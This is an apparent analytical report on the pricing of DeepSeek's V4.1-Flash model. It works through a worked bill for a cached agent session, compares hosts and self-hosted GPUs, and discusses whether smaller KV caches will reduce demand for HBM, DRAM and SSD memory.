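| Cache hits | −57% | 74% less global KV |
| New input | −32% | 38% fewer active parameters |
| Output | −9% | 23% more active parameters |

DeepSeek made its largest price cuts where the new model saves the most. Output takes more computation than before, but its price fell slightly, perhaps because more sessions now fit on each processor. Prices are only indirect evidence of costs, since DeepSeek does not publish what it spends per token.

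### The bill for a session with 50 turns

To see how these price cuts combine, suppose an agent session starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. In each of 50 turns, the software adds 3,300 tokens, such as a file or the output of a test, and the model writes 500. The context ends at 200,000 tokens.

Nothing is in the cache for the first request, so all 13,300 input tokens are new. From the second request onwards, everything from earlier turns is a cache hit. The total number of tokens read from the cache is

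Σ (10,000 + 3,800 × *k*) for *k* = 1 to 49 = 490,000 + 4,655,000 = 5,145,000

The session also has 13,300 + 49 × 3,300 = 175,000 new input tokens and 50 × 500 = 25,000 output tokens. Cache hits make up 96.7 percent of the input. The next table gives the bill in US cents at off-peak prices, and every amount doubles at peak prices.

| Part of the bill | Tokens | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
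| Cache hits | 5,145,000 | 3.60 | 1.54 | 2.06 |
| New input | 175,000 | 3.85 | 2.63 | 1.22 |
| Output | 25,000 | 1.65 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| Total | 5,345,000 | 9.10 | 5.67 | 3.43 |

The session costs 38 percent less than it did just before the launch. Cache hits account for 60 percent of the saving, the part that the smaller cache most directly explains. New input accounts for another 36 percent, probably mainly because computation in prefill fell by nearly half. The remaining 4 percent comes from the small cut in the output price.

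DeepSeek did not cut the price of cache hits as much as it shrank the cache. At a quarter of the old price, the hits in this session would cost 0.90 cents, and the whole session would cost 5.03 cents.

The bill also depends on whether the server still has the cache when the next request arrives. If the programmer takes a long break before the last turn and the server deletes the cache, the 196,200 tokens from earlier turns count as new input and cost 2.94 cents instead of 0.06. That single miss raises the bill by half and costs more than the session saves through cheaper cache hits. DeepSeek's promise to keep global KV for at least 72 hours protects users from most such misses.

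### Are cache hits a large share of agent costs?

DeepSeek wrote in its launch announcement that "Cache-hit charges often account for a large share of agent costs". In the example session, these charges make up 40 percent of the bill at V4-Flash's prices and 27 percent at V4.1-Flash's. The share varies widely in data from real agents.

Agents read far more than they write. *CacheWise* (2026) compares requests from users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with requests to chatbots. Without a cache, the agent's requests would involve about 21 times as much input per output token as the chatbot requests. But the cost depends on how much of that input is in the cache.

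Three studies give enough detail to calculate a bill at DeepSeek's prices:

- *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* gives medians for Copilot's requests. The context has 68,000 tokens, of which 63,000 are in the cache, and the model writes 247.
- *TraceLab* gives medians for single steps in its coding sessions, with 119,000 tokens from the cache, 875 new ones and 214 of output.
- *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares two set-ups for the same kind of work. With Anthropic's Opus model, Claude Code sent 15.31 billion input tokens, 99.3 percent of them cache hits, and the model wrote 20.2 million. A GLM model on the company's own servers received 900 million, with 86.4 percent cache hits, and wrote 5.06 million.

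The table shows what share of the bill the cache hits would account for if DeepSeek's models had processed the same tokens.

| Workload | Input read from cache | Share of bill, V4-Flash prices | Share of bill, V4.1-Flash prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM on company servers | 86.4% | 15% | 10% |
| Copilot, median request | 93% | 26% | 17% |
| Example session | 96.7% | 40% | 27% |
| *TraceLab*, median step | 99.3% | 71% | 58% |
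| Claude Code with Opus | 99.3% | 74% | 62% |

So the statement is true for some agents and false for others, and a few percentage points in the hit rate make the difference. If *r* is the share of input tokens that come from the cache, cache hits cost more than new input when

*r* ÷ (1 − *r*) > price of new input ÷ price of a cache hit

The ratio on the right was 31 for V4-Flash and is 50 for V4.1-Flash, so the threshold rose from 96.9 to 98 percent. The hit rate of a single step often exceeds this threshold, but that of a whole workload may not. In *TraceLab*, the median step's hit rate is above 99 percent, but the rate across all steps is 95.7 percent, because a miss can involve a very long text. At that rate and with the same amount of output, cache hits would make up about 28 percent of a V4.1-Flash bill.

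DeepSeek's statement fits other companies' prices better than its own. Franzen reports that in September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 all charged five times the normal input price for output and one-tenth of it for cache hits. At these ratios, cache hits account for 63 percent of the example session's bill.

### Other models and other hosts

Franzen compares providers using an agent that reads the same 500,000 tokens from the cache 100 times. These reads cost $0.15 on V4.1-Flash off-peak, $15 on Kimi K3 and $25 on Claude Opus 5. The comparison leaves out new input and output, for which the gap is smaller. The complete example session costs $2.44 on K3 and $4.07 on Opus 5, excluding any charge for writing to the cache. That is 43 and 72 times the V4.1-Flash bill, compared with 100 and 167 times in Franzen's example.

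Cache size explains only part of this gap. K3's cache takes 10 to 16 times as many bytes per token as V4.1-Flash's, depending on the number format, but a cache hit costs 100 times as much. K3 is also a much larger model, and Moonshot AI may earn more on each token.

Because V4.1-Flash is open-weight, other companies can sell access to it. The next table lists the prices in Merge's catalogue, in dollars per million tokens, and the cost of the example session at those prices.

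| Host | Cache hits | New input | Output | Example session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, off-peak | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 5.7 cents |
| DeepInfra, with a 30% discount | 0.0042 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 5.7 cents |
| Fireworks AI | 0.007 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 9.1 cents |
| DeepSeek, peak | 0.006 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 11.3 cents |
| Baseten | 0.03 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 23.7 cents |

Baseten matches DeepSeek's peak prices for new input and output but charges five times as much for cache hits, which doubles the bill. Fireworks AI charges what DeepSeek used to charge off-peak for V4-Flash, so its customers get none of the September price cut.

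At launch, DeepInfra charged $0.06 per million cached tokens, ten times DeepSeek's peak price. It also charged $0.30 per million for new input and $1.20 for output, so the example session would have cost 39 cents. The same session now costs about a seventh of that, even though the model needs as much memory as before. Competition is a likely reason, and better serving software may have helped.

The hosts' actual costs could also differ, because a company without DeepSeek's unreleased storage software may have to keep more data or may get fewer cache hits from the same requests.

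### Who gets the savings?

DeepSeek said in September that the new model lets it serve more users at a lower cost, and that it was "passing the savings on". Customers do pay less than they did in the preceding three and a half weeks, but more than they did at July's flat prices. The example session would have cost 4.6 cents on V4-Flash in July. On the new model, which is stronger, it costs 23 percent more off-peak and about 2.5 times as much at peak times.

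DeepSeek's prices aren't enough to calculate how much of the savings the company keeps. It may be earning more per token than it did in July, or it may have been selling V4-Flash below cost then. It also benefits if the smaller cache lets it serve more customers before buying more processors.

Former V4-Pro customers save the most. The example session cost them 27.8 cents off-peak on V4-Pro. DeepSeek now sends their requests to V4.1-Flash and charges that model's lower prices, which cuts the bill by 80 percent. Most of this saving comes from moving to a smaller model, and customers had to accept the switch to stay on DeepSeek's API.

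### Renting processors instead

A company that runs V4.1-Flash itself gets the full benefit of the smaller cache only if it has enough work for the servers. In its announcement, DeepSeek invites companies planning a deployment with "2,000 GPUs + a storage cluster" to get in touch. GPUs are the processors that run the model, and the storage cluster would hold the persistent cache. At $3,300 a month each, the GPUs alone would cost $6.6 million a month.

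That monthly rate comes from a much smaller test. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) reports that the firm paid $13,200 a month for the four processors, twice its bill for Anthropic's Claude. The set-up was also no cheaper than DeepSeek's own list price.

Downing's headline does not name the DeepSeek model. Four H200s can hold V4-Flash or V4.1-Flash but not V4-Pro, whose parameters would take about 800 gigabytes even at four bits each. The article appeared on 1 October, three weeks after V4.1-Flash's release, so the firm could well have used V4-Flash. The test therefore provides evidence about the cost of renting processors but little about the smaller cache.

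Such a rental is hard to justify at DeepSeek's prices. At off-peak prices, a customer could use V4.1-Flash to run about 233,000 sessions like the example for $13,200. To match that, the four H200s would have to process about 15,500 new input tokens and generate about 2,200 output tokens per second, nonstop for the whole month.

The firm probably had far less work than that. If its Claude bill of about $6,600 paid for sessions like the example at Opus 5 prices, it ran about 1,600 of them a month, which would cost $92 on DeepSeek's API. The "80x cheaper" claim is therefore close to the 72-fold difference for the example session, but it applies to the API, not to a rented server that is idle most of the time.

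### Why an idle server is expensive

Utilisation is the share of a server's capacity that people actually use. Because the rent is fixed,

cost per token = cost per token at full load ÷ utilisation

A server that works at full load for 40 hours a week and is idle for the other 128 has a utilisation of 24 percent, so each token costs 4.2 times as much as it would if the server ran at full load all week. A provider can reduce idle time by sharing servers between customers in many time zones and by charging less at off-peak hours.

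Processors also work less efficiently with few sessions, even when they are never idle. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that running an older DeepSeek model on H200s costs $0.17 per million tokens with about 1,024 simultaneous requests and $0.80 with about 66. Users get their text faster when there are fewer requests, so part of the extra cost pays for speed.

The cloud consultancy DoiT gives figures for teams of developers. Ten developers run two or three sessions at a time, which uses at most half the capacity of a server with eight processors. Their subscriptions to commercial coding assistants cost about $22,000 a month, and the server costs between $12,600 and $40,200 a month. For 50 developers, the subscriptions cost about $110,000 a month, three to nine times as much as the same server.

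Self-hosting looks attractive for the larger team only when compared with expensive models. If DeepSeek's API costs a seventieth as much, as in the example session, the same work would cost about $1,600 a month. DoiT's estimate is also for models with up to about 120 billion parameters, far fewer than V4.1-Flash has.

The smaller cache hardly helps a team of this size. Fifty developers have five to ten sessions running at a time. Ten sessions of 200,000 tokens take up 7 gigabytes with V4-Flash and 1.8 with V4.1-Flash, so the new model saves about 5 gigabytes of cache but needs at least 140 gigabytes more HBM for its weights. Yotta Labs considers two H200s enough for V4-Flash but recommends eight GPUs in practice for V4.1-Flash. At $3,300 per GPU, the monthly rent would rise from $6,600 to $26,400. Four H200s, the smallest of vLLM's H200 set-ups described earlier, would still double it to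 $13,200.

The Belgian research institute imec also doubts that companies will save money by running their own coding agents. It finds other reasons for running them more convincing, such as having data that must not leave the building or wanting a service that no provider can restrict.

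## Will smaller caches reduce demand for memory chips?

DeepSeek's smaller cache has had no visible effect on demand for HBM so far. In December 2026, three months after the release of V4.1-Flash, Samsung was still raising its memory prices. Some cloud companies have begun to order less server memory and fewer SSDs, but that could have several causes. DeepSeek's saving is tiny compared with the whole market. Demand would fall noticeably only if many other developers shrank their caches faster than AI use grows.

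### The fall in memory shares on 11 September

Shares in Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, two of the three main makers of HBM, fell in Seoul on Friday 11 September, the day after the release. Late that morning Samsung was down 4 percent and SK Hynix 3.45 percent, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul shares narrow losses late Friday morning amid inflation concerns* (2026). Samsung closed down 3.53 percent and SK Hynix 2.21 percent, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares dip 1.76% on rising oil prices, inflation woes* (2026).

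Taipei Times' *DeepSeek tests South Korean memory makers' stocks with demand doubts* (2026), a Bloomberg story, names DeepSeek's statement about HBM as one cause of the fall in memory makers' shares, alongside fears of higher US interest rates. It says most investors saw the news as a short-term setback. Reporters in Seoul explained the day's fall without mentioning DeepSeek. Lee (2026), in *KOSPI falls on higher oil prices, global bond yields*, quotes Lee Kyoung-min of Daishin Securities, who blamed US Treasury yields, investors' caution before new US inflation figures, and oil prices, which had just risen above $100 a barrel.

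The KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, lost 1.76 percent that day. Samsung fell about 1.8 percentage points more than the index, and SK Hynix about half a point more. These gaps somewhat understate the effect of chip news, because the two companies make up a large part of the index. Even so, most of SK Hynix's loss probably had little to do with DeepSeek.

Chip shares had fallen more sharply in March, when Google researchers presented TurboQuant, a compression technique that reportedly needs only one-sixth of the memory. Samsung fell 4.71 percent and SK Hynix 6.23 percent, as fnnews (2026) reported, yet memory prices kept rising for months afterwards. Three trading days after the September fall, the Seoul market closed sharply higher as investors bought chip shares at lower prices, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul stocks snap 4-day losing streak on chip bargain hunting* (2026).

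### Why demand could fall

Memory has become so expensive that buyers have a strong reason to use less of it. In August, the market research firm TrendForce estimated in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that DRAM and NAND flash (the type of chip in SSDs) would account for 47 percent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. TrendForce also expected total capital spending to grow by half in 2027, so memory spending would more than double. DeepSeek has published its design and weights, and any of these companies can copy them.

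*記憶體太貴逼AI業者省著用！DeepSeek把HBM需求砍至1/4 產業掀起「省記憶體革命」* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese business magazine 理財周刊, compares V4.1-Flash to phones and PCs that now come with less memory because memory costs too much. The magazine expects prices to keep rising for a few quarters and then push customers to economise. In its view, the long-run outcome depends on whether AI use grows faster than the memory needed per request shrinks. The article also states that a single model now needs only 25 percent as much HBM, but this figure leaves out the model's weights.

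Two analysts are pessimistic about the memory makers for reasons unrelated to caches. In *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (Lee, 2026), Jim Handy of the research firm Objective Analysis estimates that companies such as Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI put roughly 40 percent of their revenue into capital spending, which pays off only if demand for AI keeps growing fast. Handy doubts that it will, and expects memory prices to return eventually to their 2024 level. In *Samsung, SK hynix tumble as analysts split on chip outlook* (Choi, 2026), Lee Joo-wan warns that Samsung's and SK Hynix's shares could fall further. Lee Joo-wan says the companies' earnings depend more on rising prices than on rising production, so they would suffer if prices fell.

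Handy's doubt still matters for the argument about caches. If use grows slowly, nothing makes up for the memory that a smaller cache saves.

### Why demand might not fall

Ha SeokKeun, chief investment officer at Eugene Asset Management, told Bloomberg that DeepSeek's model could raise worries about chip demand in the near term. Ha expects new models from companies like Meta and OpenAI to matter more, because they increase actual use of AI. *AI模型稱節省記憶體 三星、SK海力士股價應聲下跌* (葉, 2026) cites unnamed analysts who say the saving applies only to the KV cache, not to all the memory in a data centre. They also think lower costs will lead more companies to build AI into their products.

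Lower prices alone are unlikely to bring enough new use to offset the smaller caches. Users would have to keep 3.9 times as much text in the cache to fill the same HBM as before, and about eight times as much to fill the same SSDs, but the long agent session in the previous section became only 38 percent cheaper. Use also grows for other reasons, however. In May, Counterpoint Research predicted in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 31 KV Cache Meets Memory Wall* (2026) that growing caches would continue to drive demand for memory, even though software companies were looking for ways to use less.

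V4.1-Flash's weights also take up more memory than V4-Flash's, and some of its savings come only from moving data to another kind of chip. The Engram tables and the pool of sliding-window KV both take up host memory. A company that switches models may therefore buy fewer SSDs but more DRAM.

Another objection concerns how companies buy HBM. In *The memory trade doubts*, an investor newsletter, aaig points out that HBM comes in stacks, each of which adds capacity and bandwidth (the amount of data the processor can read per second) in a fixed proportion. If bandwidth limits how fast a model generates text, a buyer needs just as many stacks after the cache has shrunk.

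This argument works for texts of ordinary length but less well for very long ones, because V4.1-Flash also reads less of its cache there. The layouts and formats described earlier give these approximate amounts per output token:

| Tokens in context | V4-Flash reads | V4.1-Flash reads |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 17 MB | 16 MB |
| 1,048,576 | 478 MB | 191 MB |

The processor also has to read the weights, and V4.1-Flash uses 23 percent more of them for each output token. A server can use one read of the weights for many requests, but each request has its own cache.

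A smaller cache could increase demand for SSDs by making it practical to store the cache on them. Another investor newsletter, fundaai's *deepdeepseek v4 the inflection point*, argued this about V4, whose cache is about a tenth the size of V3.2's. The smaller cache helped DeepSeek move stored text from HBM and DRAM to SSD, and the newsletter concluded that demand for NAND would grow exponentially. With V4.1-Flash, the same text needs only an eighth of the SSD space, so the amount of text stored on SSDs would have to grow more than eightfold to outweigh the saving.

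### How much memory does DeepSeek save?

A rough calculation shows how little HBM one service saves. The amount of text in HBM at any moment is

tokens in HBM = tokens processed per second × seconds each request stays there

DeepSeek's figure of 155 trillion tokens a day for one cluster equals 1.8 billion per second. If we assume a request stays in HBM for 30 seconds, the cluster holds about 54 billion tokens at a time. V4.1-Flash saves 2,581 bytes per token, or 139,000 gigabytes in total, about as much HBM as 720 GB200 processors have.

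In November, TrendForce put the 2027 price of HBM4, the current generation, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That is $24 to $44 per gigabyte, so the cluster saves HBM worth $3 million to $6 million. TrendForce forecasts that the world's DRAM output in 2027 will be worth $1,153 billion. Even if requests stayed in HBM ten times as long, the saving would be less than 0.01% of that.

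The saving would be larger if other developers copied the design, because many of their models have bigger caches. GLM-5.3, for example, needs about 54,000 bytes of cache per token. Reducing that to 890 bytes would save roughly $70 million to $125 million of HBM at the same traffic. Saving a billion dollars would take about ten services of this size.

DeepSeek saves far more SSD space. Its persistent cache has room for 113 million gigabytes, and without the eightfold reduction it would need about 790 million more. At an assumed price of one dollar per gigabyte, the extra space would cost $0.8 billion, or about a quarter of a percent of the NAND output implied by TrendForce's figures for 2026. However, DeepSeek might not have bought all those drives, because it could have kept the old model's cache for a shorter time.

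### Memory prices since the release

TrendForce's forecasts of contract prices, the prices large buyers negotiate with manufacturers, show how the market has changed. 葉's article gives the figures for early 2026. TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026) gives those for the third quarter, and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives those for the fourth. EconoTimes gives the DRAM forecasts for 2027, and 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) gives those for NAND.

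| Quarter | DRAM, change from previous quarter | NAND, change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | +90 to 95% | – |
| Q2 2026 | +58 to 63% | +70 to 75% |
| Q3 2026 | +13 to 18% | – |
| Q4 2026 | +10 to 15% | +15 to 20% |
| Q1 2027 | +5 to 10% | −5 to 0% |
| Q2 2027 | +3 to 8% | Falling |
| Q3 and Q4 2027 | 0 to +5% each | Falling |

DRAM price increases slowed most between the second and third quarters. TrendForce forecast that slowdown in early July, two months before V4.1-Flash, and attributed it to weaker consumer demand and already high prices. Together, the four forecasts for 2026 imply that DRAM costs about four times as much at the end of the year as at the start. A cache a quarter of the size, kept in ordinary DRAM, would therefore cost about as much as the full-sized one did a year earlier.

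Actual price increases in the fourth quarter may have been larger than forecast. Samsung is raising its DRAM prices by around 20 percent, with the largest increases in HBM and server DRAM, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Raises 4Q DRAM Prices by Around 20% QoQ* (2026), published on 8 December. Samsung could hardly do that if customers had lost interest in HBM. The Korea Times reported that Samsung's third-quarter operating profit was the highest of any company in the world, but that quarter ended only 20 days after the release.

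### Fewer orders from some cloud companies

Orders for server memory were still growing in October. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports TrendForce's finding that cloud companies and server makers had ordered more to prepare for AI agents, and that manufacturers could not keep up.

On 25 November, TrendForce lowered its forecasts for 2027. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports that some cloud companies had begun to cut some of their demand for server DRAM and SSDs in the fourth quarter. Other cloud companies quickly took up the DRAM, so TrendForce expects it to stay scarce. TrendForce expects total NAND demand to fall while production rises considerably, which would leave a surplus.

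This is the only evidence from these months that looks like an effect of smaller caches. V4.1-Flash also reduces the need for SSDs most and increases the need for host memory. But the drop in NAND demand is probably far too large to have been caused by DeepSeek, whose own saving is about a quarter of a percent of NAND output. High prices or doubts about the return on AI spending could have led to the same cuts.

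Not everyone expects a surplus. Four days before TrendForce's announcement, Choi reported that KB Securities expected demand for enterprise SSDs to rise 54 percent in 2027 and NAND prices to rise 30 percent. The two price forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because KB Securities compares whole years. If prices start 2027 very high and then fall, their average for the year could still be higher than in 2026.

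### Why the effect of smaller caches is hard to isolate

Share prices do little to answer this question because they also respond to other events. Between 11 September and 20 November, Samsung's shares lost 29 percent and SK Hynix's 39 percent, far more than on the day after DeepSeek's release. 格隆汇's *存储股崩了，发生了什么？* (2026) attributes the October losses partly to the early end of large share buybacks and to progress at CXMT, a Chinese competitor. It also mentions a 20 percent drop in smartphone shipments. On 6 November, both companies' shares fell about 10 percent during the day because of fears about AI data centres, according to Choi's *Samsung, SK hynix slide 10% as AI data center fears spread* (2026).

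Demand can also fall without a visible effect on sales or prices. In September, manufacturers were meeting only about 60 percent of customers' demand, according to 이데일리's *'삼전닉스 반등' 걱정된다면 보세요…AI 우려 무색 '주문 폭주'* (2026). At that level, demand could fall by 40 percent before manufacturers had any chips left over. The real margin is probably smaller, since buyers tend to order more than they need in a shortage.

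Long-term contracts delay the effect further. Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, reported in September that manufacturers were still signing such contracts. Some contracts limit how far prices can move, according to 蘇, so contract prices can lag behind the market. A cloud company with a multi-year contract also can't cut its purchases as soon as its models need less memory.

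Other developers will also need time to copy DeepSeek's design. CSA2 and CED determine how a model's layers work together, so a developer has to train a new model to use them. Researchers outside DeepSeek have trained small CED models, but these have no effect on memory orders. FP4 storage can spread faster, because a company can add it to an existing model, as NVIDIA's researchers did with Kimi K3. K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash also have their own methods of reducing their caches, so if memory orders fall in 2027, DeepSeek's design will be only one of several possible technical causes.
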